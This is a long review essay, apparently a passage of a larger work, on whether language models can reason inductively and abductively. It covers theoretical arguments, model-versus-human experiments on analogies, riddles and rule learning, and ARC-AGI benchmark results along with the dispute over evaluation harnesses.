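In August 2023, Reaction Wheel's *AI and the Structure of Reasoning* set out an argument aimed directly at runaway self-improvement:

1. Deduction cannot justify itself. People trust it because it has worked, which is an inductive reason.
2. Induction cannot justify itself either, as Hume showed. People must therefore have a more general way of thinking, which the essay calls "Invention" and which includes abduction.
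3. A system confined to one level of reasoning cannot come up with the next.
4. Generative AI is confined to induction.
5. So generative AI can make small improvements to itself, but it cannot invent the technology that would take it beyond its limits.

The essay supports the third premise with historical evidence. The rule-based AI of the 1950s to 1970s never turned itself into machine learning, and people had to make the change. The essay predicts that machine learning will level off in the same way, and reports signs in 2023 that it was already doing so.

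The third premise confuses justifying a method with producing it. Hume's argument concerns only justification, so it doesn't show that a process lacking a certain kind of reasoning can never produce a system that has it. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without reasoning, as the essay acknowledges. Machine learning programs also run on computers that only follow fixed rules, so a rule-following machine can perform induction if it runs the right program.

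The historical evidence is weak too, because the early programs played draughts and proved theorems and were not used to design AI. Progress has not levelled off either, and the METR estimate mentioned earlier suggests that it has sped up since 2024. That leaves the fourth premise, which raises the question of whether a trained network can do abduction, as Larson's argument does.

An essay in Glass Bead draws on Hume, Goodman and Putnam to make a related argument that a purely inductive system cannot be a general intelligence. But the limits they identified apply to people too, and an AI system does not have to be purely inductive, since a language model can pass a problem to a program that does deduction.

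### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show roughly that if every possible rule is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they have not seen. This may look like a barrier to any general learning method.

For example, suppose a hidden rule labels each number from 1 to 10 "yes" or "no", and a learner sees the labels of the first seven. There are eight ways to label the other three, and all of them fit what the learner has seen. If the learner predicts "no" for all three, then across the eight possibilities it gets all three right once, two right three times, one right three times, and none right once. That makes 12 correct answers out of 24, or half. Every other set of predictions also scores half, so studying the first seven labels is no better on average than tossing a coin.

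A critic could turn this into an argument against AI:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method beats any other.
2. Flexible reasoning requires a method that does well on all possible problems.
3. So no trained network can reason flexibly.

The same count applies to a person playing the game, so the second premise would rule out human flexibility too. People learn successfully because the problems they meet tend to have patterns, whereas most of the possible ways to label a hundred numbers "yes" or "no" have none. So people too rely on assumptions that suit their problems. They get these assumptions from evolution and experience, and networks get theirs from their design and training.

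In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that training cannot produce a general intelligence, because a network works only on data that resemble its training data, and human intelligence is too complex and changeable for any training set to represent. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people have built the internet and the global economy without being able to model them. People also regularly face situations that their experience does not represent. For example, a visitor to a foreign country can usually work out how to buy a train ticket. The two sides disagree about how far a network can go beyond its training data.

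### How training can produce a Bayesian learner

The main theoretical reply to these critics is that training on many tasks can give a network a general method for learning new ones. This reply concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its input with no change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt containing the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the start of a sentence about Marie Curie. The language model GPT-3 continued with "Polish", although the prompt contained no instruction to name nationalities.

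A simple case shows how training could lead to this. Imagine a bag of coins, half of which land heads 80% of the time and half 20% of the time. For each training sequence, someone draws a new coin and tosses it repeatedly, and the network has to predict each toss. What should it predict after a first toss of heads? By Bayes' rule, there is now an 80% chance that the coin favours heads, so the probability of another head is:

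0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The network doesn't need Bayes' rule to find this number. Among all the training sequences that start with heads, 68% continue with heads. On the logarithmic loss used for Solomonoff's mixture, a prediction of 68% has an average loss of 0.904 bits, compared with 0.962 bits for 80% and 1 bit for 50%. Training to reduce the loss therefore pushes the network towards 68%. After two heads, it pushes the network towards 76% for the same reason. The trained network behaves as if it were updating its beliefs about the coin.

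The general result has the same form. If θ stands for a task and c for the examples in the input, the prediction of y with the lowest average loss is:

P(y | c) = the sum of P(y | θ) × P(θ | c) over all tasks θ

This is the weighted average over hypotheses from the number game, with the mixture of training tasks as the prior. The proof that Agarwal and colleagues give takes only a few lines and holds for any kind of network, but it depends on three assumptions:

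- *Enough training*: *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the result for the limit of infinite data and model capacity.
- *A suitable network*: the network must be able to represent the Bayesian prediction, and training must find it.
- *Familiar tasks*: new tasks must come from the same population as the training tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the method a transformer learns is useful only relative to such a population.

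Xie and colleagues extended the idea to a simplified model of text. Each document in their model has a hidden "concept", such as the typical layout of a short biography, which a network must infer to predict the document well. A prompt made of examples has an unusual format, since few biographies jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the format obscures. Under that condition, the weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples are added. But they had to assume that the right concept was one of those behind the training documents.

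That assumption limits the reply. The theory explains how a trained network could identify a rule it has never seen in a new sequence, which is much more than repeating its training data. It doesn't explain how a network could adopt a hypothesis that its training gave no weight. The range of rules a language model could identify would then depend on how many kinds of rule its training text contains, directly or in combination.

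### Do real networks behave this way?

Small transformers can come very close to the Bayesian ideal. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tests, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different symbol. After seeing 15 of the pairs, a perfect reasoner would give each of the five unused symbols a 20% chance of coming next. There are about 2.4 billion billion such codes, so a network can't memorise them. The transformer's uncertainty differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits, compared with 1.85 bits for a network of similar size without attention. But the task requires only ruling out used symbols, and Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to have shown that transformers choose between models in a Bayesian way in general.

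Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested transformers on harder problems. In one, two independent processes generated each sequence, but a code that changed from sequence to sequence hid which symbols belonged to which states. A small transformer did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored this hidden structure. A larger transformer with more training nearly matched the Bayesian predictor that used the structure. The transformer's excess loss was 0.040 bits per symbol, and the predictor's was 0.038.

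In the test most relevant here, Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on pairs of independent processes with a fixed code, then scrambled the code so that the assumption of independence no longer held. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was still 2.31 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the true source. For the Bayesian predictor with the same wrong assumption, the gap was 2.30 bits. In theory, further examples would never remove this excess loss. They expect language models to behave similarly on unfamiliar kinds of text, but their largest network had only 26 million weights and their data were artificial.

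Other results on unfamiliar tasks are more favourable. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes a proof that training on a mixture of smoother and rougher curves lets a network learn new curves at the best possible rate, even if they come from a different mixture, as long as it is close to the one used in training.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) provides the clearest evidence against the Bayesian account of large language models. Suppose a coin has landed heads six times in ten, and a model gives a 60% chance of heads on the next toss. Let the model make up the next 20 tosses and predict the one after. It has received no new information, so its prediction should still be 60%, averaged over many runs. Falck and colleagues found that in some settings the predictions of models including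 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted as the invented sequences got longer. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian reasoner's would.

These models are now several generations old. The test also rules out only a Bayesian reasoner that ignores the order of the data, and order usually matters in the text language models train on. People's judgments also depend on the order in which they receive evidence, so the induction premise does not require perfect consistency.

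*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that transformers trained to fit lines to examples in their input fail when the kind of input changes, even though a network that had learned the standard statistical method would not. It describes the failure as consistent with memorisation, and concludes that the theory of in-context learning is not settled even for tasks where such learning works.

### Which arguments experiments can test

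Most of these arguments lead to predictions about what AI systems will fail to do. Even abduction can be tested. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduced Elenchos, a test of whether language models can infer the hidden hypothesis behind behaviour they observe.

| Argument | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Larson | Models fail when the right explanation is not a familiar one |
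| Floridi and colleagues | Models fail when a familiar problem changes form, and offer explanations when the evidence supports none |
| Fodor | Models overlook relevant facts that nobody has pointed out to them |
| Popper and Deutsch | Trained networks never produce new explanations that survive testing |
| Reaction Wheel | AI systems improve existing methods but never find a fundamentally new one |
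| No-free-lunch theorems | None that separates networks from people |
| In-context learning as Bayesian inference | Models learn quickly from examples of familiar kinds of rule, and keep making errors on unfamiliar kinds however many examples they see |

Any claim that a network lacks real understanding whatever it produces is beyond the reach of such tests.

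## Experiments that give models and people the same problems

If a language model only reproduces patterns from its training text, as Floridi and colleagues think, it should fail when a familiar problem changes form. Researchers have tested this and related predictions by giving models and people the same problems. These comparisons are hard to make fair. The problem may have appeared in the model's training data, which is known as contamination. The model may also respond to surface cues, such as the typical wording of a riddle, rather than to the meaning of the question. A model that gets as many answers right as people do may still fail on quite different problems.

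### Analogies in altered alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change into another and applies the same change to a new string. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should become *i j k m*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that the language model GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on several kinds of analogy, including this one.

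Critics suspected contamination, since the ordinary alphabet is common in training text. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) tested GPT-3 on a made-up alphabet, and it did worse. Suppose the alphabet begins *x y l k w b f z t n*. If *x y l k* becomes *x y l w*, the last letter has moved one place along, so *w b f z* should become *w b f t*. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, which gives *w b f n*.

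Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the positions of up to 20 letters in the alphabet. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate, while people did about as well as before. The models could usually identify the next letter in the new alphabet, so they had apparently understood the instructions.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that GPT-4 was failing at counting. To find the letter two places after *z* in an unfamiliar list, it had to locate *z* and count from there, which language models of the time did badly. Webb and colleagues gave the one-place problems to 99 people and the two-place problems to 97 others. GPT-4 on its own did worse than people. When it could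 write and run code, it did about as well as they did, and it used the code only to look up the positions of letters.

However, some of the improvement may have come from extra reasoning rather than the ability to count. GPT-4 usually reasoned at length before answering when it could use code, but had to answer without any explanation when it couldn't. The test with code was also small, with 60 problems of each version.

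Some newer models can solve the kinds of problems that earlier models failed. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models Webb and colleagues' test, using 600 problems of each version. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the one-place problems and 97% of the two-place ones. The people in the earlier experiment had solved 51.5% of the two-place problems, though they were online volunteers paid three dollars for at most ten minutes' work. Other models still did poorly. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 59% of the one-place problems and 29.5% of the two-place ones.

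Long and colleagues used only one altered alphabet, which Webb and colleagues had also used. It had been public for more than two years, so contamination is possible here too. Using a new alphabet for each problem would be a better test.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, used contamination instead of trying to avoid it. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick no longer applied.

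In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. How is this possible? The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is the day after Sunday. A solver who judges the question by its surface features will look for a trick in both versions.

Nine models answered each question ten times, and 100 adults recruited through Princeton University answered six questions each. The averages and three of the individual models are shown here:

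| | Real riddles | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models and people had almost the same overall accuracy, at 68% and 66%, but they made opposite kinds of errors. About 91% of the models' errors on the altered versions came from treating the problem as if it had a trick. On the real riddles, 58% of people's errors came from taking the riddle too literally.

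To measure contamination, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each reproduce 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But a model can remember a riddle and still solve the altered version. Gemini had memorised as many riddles as Claude and still answered 86% of the altered versions correctly.

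The experiment probably makes the models look less flexible than they are. Fascendini and colleagues did not turn on extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, for any of the nine models. People also saw three real riddles and three altered ones in the same session, so they could notice that some of the questions were straightforward. The models were given each question separately, and asking how a cowboy could possibly arrive on Sunday and leave on Monday does seem to hint at a trick.

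Fascendini and colleagues accept that the models may reasonably expect a trick, given past riddles, but object that they don't check whether the current question needs one. This is a failure of range, one of the four criteria, because the models apply a method for one kind of problem to a different kind that only looks similar.

### Learning a rule from feedback

Psychologists have long used a task that doesn't depend on well-known puzzles. The learner sees a small set of shapes of different sizes and colours and guesses which are "wudsy", a made-up word. After each set, the learner finds out the right answers. The hidden rule might be "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in the set".

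In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025; published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026), Loo, Pavlick and Feiman tested language models on 112 such rules, with about 75 shapes for each. The human results came from an earlier experiment with an average of 22 people per rule. Feiman told The Brown Daily Herald that the task tests how people "adjust their hypotheses in light of evidence" (*LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, 2026), which is the criterion of revision.

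Thirty-four of the rules depended only on a shape's own features. For these rules, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the last quarter of the shapes correctly, and people labelled 93.2% correctly. The other 78 rules could depend on the rest of the set, as "the only medium-sized object" does. On these, GPT-4 scored 73.7%, people scored 79.2%, and Gemma-7B, a much smaller model from Google, scored 78.4%.

An earlier study had given GPT-4 the same rules and shapes and found that it did much worse than people. Loo and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt may explain the difference between the two studies' results, or that OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Either way, a poor result with one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

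Good results also need careful interpretation. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule, its final rule was equivalent to the true one in 44% of the simpler cases and none of the harder ones. For example, when the true rule was "the only blue object", GPT-4 settled on "small blue rectangle or triangle". That fitted 82% of the examples it had seen, but would fail on a large blue circle with no other blue object beside it. People may also use patchwork rules like this, but their descriptions in the original experiment were too vague to compare.

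A further test showed that matching people's accuracy is different from matching their errors. Loo and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-7B on the correct labels and another on the labels people gave. The copy trained on correct labels reached 92.7% accuracy but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers. The copy trained on people's labels was less accurate but accounted for 84.8%. Its accuracy often dipped at the same points as people's, usually where a new example contradicted the best guess so far.

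This resemblance also held for 20 rules that Loo and colleagues had left out of the training, many of which shared parts with the training rules. It did not hold for rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, where the trained model behaved almost exactly like the untrained one.

The induction premise requires human-level performance, so a model with unusual errors could still satisfy it. But the errors help predict how a model will do on other problems. A model that has found the real rule should keep succeeding on new sets of shapes, unlike one with a patchwork rule.

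### Preferring simple explanations

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, people usually want the one that explains the most with the fewest assumptions. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether models find it, using facts about invented creatures to reduce the risk of training-data contamination.

Suppose that rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is some other dalpist. All three are rainy. The hypothesis "all dalpists are rainy" explains all three observations. A model could instead answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. This answer is also valid, but each of its three hypotheses explains only one observation. Sun and Saparov scored an answer by the average number of times its hypotheses are used to explain the observations, divided by the same average for the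 best answer. The longer answer therefore scores 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

When a problem had one missing fact and one level of categories, every model found the simplest hypothesis more than 80% of the time. Problems with several missing facts were much harder. Adding a second level of categories cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for all the models except GPT-4o, even though the average number of missing facts rose only from 3 to 3.5. With four levels, a typical problem had 47 background facts, 20 observations and six or seven missing facts. The models could still explain all the observations at least 20% of the time, but they rarely did so in the simplest way. They sometimes reversed a category, concluding that all rompuses are dalpists when the evidence showed that all dalpists are rompuses, or repeated an observation as a hypothesis.

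GPT-5.4 and o3, two OpenAI models built for extended reasoning, did better than the older Llama 3 at every level. They found valid explanations more often than the simplest ones, and the gap widened as the problems became more complex.

Worked examples in the prompt made the answers to the hardest problems simpler, but only if the examples were as complex as the problem. This fits the theory that in-context learning works best on familiar kinds of task.

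Sun and Saparov conclude that the models fall short of "human-level parsimony", but nobody measured how well people do on these problems. Three people with graduate-level science or engineering degrees chose the best of three hypotheses for each of 100 questions, and their majority choice agreed with the scoring formula 79% of the time. That supports the formula as a measure of quality, but it doesn't show whether the three could have come up with the best hypothesis themselves. Many people would surely struggle to keep track of 47 facts about dalpists.

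### Choosing what to observe

In all the experiments so far, the researcher decides what the solver sees. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested how solvers choose evidence. A player faces four buttons that light up red or green. One lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons 2 to 15 times and then says which one is biased. Up to three buttons are unavailable at any moment.

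Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If the player presses button A and sees red, Bayes' rule raises the chance for A to:

0.25 × 0.9 ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 37.5%

A green light would lower it to about 6%. The best strategy is to press whichever available button is currently most likely to be the biased one. Even a perfect player wins only about 68% of games, because the shorter games provide too little evidence.

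Forty-six people played 100 games each and won about 61%, roughly the same as the best models. Guiomar and colleagues then worked out how often a perfect reasoner would have won with each player's own presses. For people the figure was about 66.5%. They had therefore lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons, and another 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw. The models had the opposite profile when they used extended reasoning:

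| Player | Points lost by choosing the wrong buttons | Points lost by drawing the wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high reasoning effort | 4.6 | 2.2 |

Across eight models, extended reasoning recovered an average of 10.9 points lost to wrong conclusions but only 3.0 points lost to poor button choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model whose button choices were not significantly worse than people's.

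The task also requires players to revise their guesses, since a run of green lights should make them give up a favoured button. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. After 15 presses, the button it named had on average only a 52% chance of being the biased one, given what it had seen. High effort raised this to 80%.

Training the Centaur models on people's behaviour in psychology experiments did not produce human strategies here, and the models performed close to chance.

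There are two reasons for caution about the human advantage. First, the models could waste a turn by naming an unavailable button, while people used a screen that didn't let them press one. These mistakes may account for part of the gap between models and people, although extended reasoning still helped conclusions more than choices when Guiomar and colleagues left out games that contained them. Second, the best strategy is unusually simple, because the player only has to keep pressing the current favourite. People's success with it doesn't show that they would be better than models at the Popperian habit of trying to refute a favourite idea.

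### Training models to reason inductively

Developers could also try to improve inductive reasoning by training it directly. Zhang and colleagues did this with two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B. They trained the models on more than 10,000 invented situations, for which probabilistic programs had calculated how likely each answer was.

The training made Llama's answers more like people's. On sports scenarios with patterns of results that were not in its training data, its answers accounted for 77.5% of the variation in people's average judgments, up from 50.9%. The programs' answers accounted for 76.9%. Some of the improvement transferred to other subjects. A version of Llama trained only on sports came closer to the programs' answers on questions about healthcare.

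On outside tests, the training improved Llama's calibration more than its accuracy. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 60.0% to 61.2%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 11. Its largest accuracy gain on the multiple-choice tests was from 54.5% to 58.1% on Winogrande, a test of common sense. Better calibration is useful in research, where someone has to decide whether a result is solid enough to build on. But it is far from a general ability to form new hypotheses, and Zhang and colleagues did not test open-ended problems.

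Gemini 3.1 Pro is a far more capable model than Llama, but its answers were further from the programs' answers than even the untrained Llama's. This is only weak evidence that Gemini reasons badly, because the programs' answers depend on assumptions that another language model chose, and Gemini may have made different ones.

Training doesn't always generalise this well. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland taught people and language models the same new material, training the models by adjusting their weights. People could apply what they had learned to new cases, but the models largely could not, and were more influenced by their prior expectations. The people who did best built efficient mental representations of the material as they learned. A model may do better with the same material in its input instead of trained into its weights.

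### How far newer models may differ

The experiments differ in how recent their models are and in how good a human comparison they provide:

| Task | Most capable or recent models | Human comparison | Criteria tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered alphabets | GPT-5.4, Kimi-K3 | 196 people in an earlier experiment | Range, economy |
| Altered riddles | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 people | Range |
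| "Wudsy" shapes | GPT-4, Gemma-7B | About 22 people per rule | Economy, revision |
| Invented creatures | GPT-5.4, o3 | Three people, who only chose between hypotheses | Range, economy |
| Red and green buttons | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 people | Choice of evidence, revision |
| Sports scenarios | Llama-3-8B after training, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judgments from an earlier study | Economy, range |

The altered alphabets give the clearest comparison between generations of models. GPT-4 needed code to match people in 2024, while GPT-5.4 solved nearly every problem in 2026. GPT-4's results on the "wudsy" shapes could be equally out of date, especially because it did not use extended reasoning. OpenAI has released GPT-6 since GPT-5.4, so even the most recent of these experiments may understate what current systems can do.

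Progress has been uneven, though. Claude Opus 4.6 is much stronger than GPT-4, yet without extended reasoning it failed about two thirds of the altered riddles, most of which a child could answer. Extended reasoning might fix many of those errors, as it did for conclusions in the button game. It helped much less with choosing buttons, so that weakness may take longer to disappear. The button game is also very simple, and puzzles such as those in the later versions of Chollet's ARC are a harder test of whether a model can explore.

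## Puzzles and games whose rules must be discovered

Chollet's ARC test is now called ARC-AGI. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), the solver plays a simple video game without instructions. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and a yearly contest.

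### A grid puzzle

In this small puzzle, made up for illustration, each letter is a coloured square (red, green, blue, yellow or purple) and each dot is a black one:

```
         Input              Output
Pair 1   R . . . . . .      R . . . . . .
         . . . G G . .      . . . R R . .
         . . . G . . .      . . . R . . .
```

Pair 2   B . . . . . .      B . . . . . .
         . . G . . G .      . . G . . B .
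         . . . . . G G      . . . . . B B

Pair 3   Y . . . . . .      Y . . . . . .
         . . G G . G G      . . Y Y . G G
         . . G G . . G      . . Y Y . . G

Test     P . . . . . .      ?
         . . G . G G G
         . . G . G . G
```

Pair 1 fits both "green turns red" and "the green shape takes the colour of the corner square". Pair 2 rules out the first rule, because nothing in it turns red. But pair 2 has two green shapes, and only one changes. The rule might apply to the shape on the right, the larger shape, or any shape with at least three squares. In pair 3, a four-square shape on the left changes and a three-square shape on the right doesn't, so only "the larger shape" still fits. In the test grid, the five-square arch should turn purple and the two-square bar should stay green.

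The corner square works as a key, which is typical of ARC-AGI-2. *Continual-ARC* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2 as having symbols whose meaning depends on the grid, rules that combine or apply only in some contexts, and grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver needs range as well as economy. The puzzle's designer has already chosen the evidence, so the solver doesn't need to.

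Language models did badly on such puzzles for years. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the test's public practice puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

ARC-AGI-2 was harder, and the winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.03%. Yi-Chia Chen won the next year with 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same figure and confirms that it comes from hidden puzzles. Contest entries run without internet access, so they can't use the big commercial models, which have also improved. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score that ARC Prize (2025) had verified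 for these models by December 2025, at 37.6%, while ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026.

### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and accepts a few key presses or clicks. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which patches of colour are objects, or how to win. If one key moves a white square to the right, the white square is probably the player's character. A green patch ahead of it could be a wall, a door or the goal, and the player can only find out by walking into it.

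*Schema* (2026) explains that there are 25 public games with six to ten levels each, and that later levels often add new mechanics. *Memento 3* (2026) describes one game in which fog hides everything outside the player's immediate surroundings in the last level. ARC Prize keeps other games hidden, including a "semi-private" set it uses to test commercial models.

To set a human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the details. Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. An AI system's score for the level is then:

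(baseline actions ÷ the system's actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps 25% of the credit (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). Each level is weighted by its number, so the sixth counts six times as much as the first. In a six-level game, a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 21, or 29%. One that finishes all six levels with 40% more actions than the baseline scores 51%. Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can think, or run a program to analyse past moves, without lowering its score, according to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

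A score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves, because the baseline leaves out players who gave up on a level and squaring the ratio heavily penalizes levels completed slowly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

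When ARC-AGI-3 appeared on 25 March 2026, the best model scored 0.51% on the semi-private games, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put those two models at 0.43% and 0.18%. Claude Opus 5 then set a record of 30.2% on 24 July, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes as including five public games that no model had beaten before. From September, ARC Prize reported two scores for some models, because it had begun to test them in two different harnesses:

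| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page confirms the 100% for GPT-6.2, and Faisal reports the 70.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra in the other, so the choice of harness changes which company appears to be ahead.

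GPT-6 Astra also explored efficiently. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

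### The harness dispute

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play these games. OpenAI blamed two features of ARC Prize's harness. First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Second, once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness discarded the oldest part, so the model also lost access to its early moves.

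OpenAI's own harness retained the reasoning and used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation instead of losing the start of it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol now solved all six levels. OpenAI argued that this was the fairer test because its models train with these settings and customers use them too. *When the harness decides success* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so we can't tell how much each setting contributed.

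ARC Prize argues that the standard harness makes comparisons between companies fair because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game but leaves the model to choose what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with that. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but he accepted it provided they report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

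The dispute resumed when GPT-6 Astra came out. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that many people had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Constantin also drew attention to the effect of reasoning effort:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
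|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than in the standard harness at maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, the model should have little private reasoning to retain, so the adapter probably helps in other ways too, perhaps by preserving more of the game's history.

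Constantin's title goes too far, though. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only a few scribbled notes would play badly. With a normal memory, they would play much better, but they would still have to work out the rules themselves. The Provider Adapter likewise provides a model with memory but not with instructions for investigating a game.

Other harnesses do more of the work. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, makes a model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. The agent in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) has to attach a prediction to each batch of moves. Sol's scores on the public games show how much such software can add:

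| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last figure is slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. Developers could also study the public games while building their harnesses. Even so, the same model went from failing most of the test to nearly completing it. NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30% on its own to 100% inside NVIDIA's agent system.

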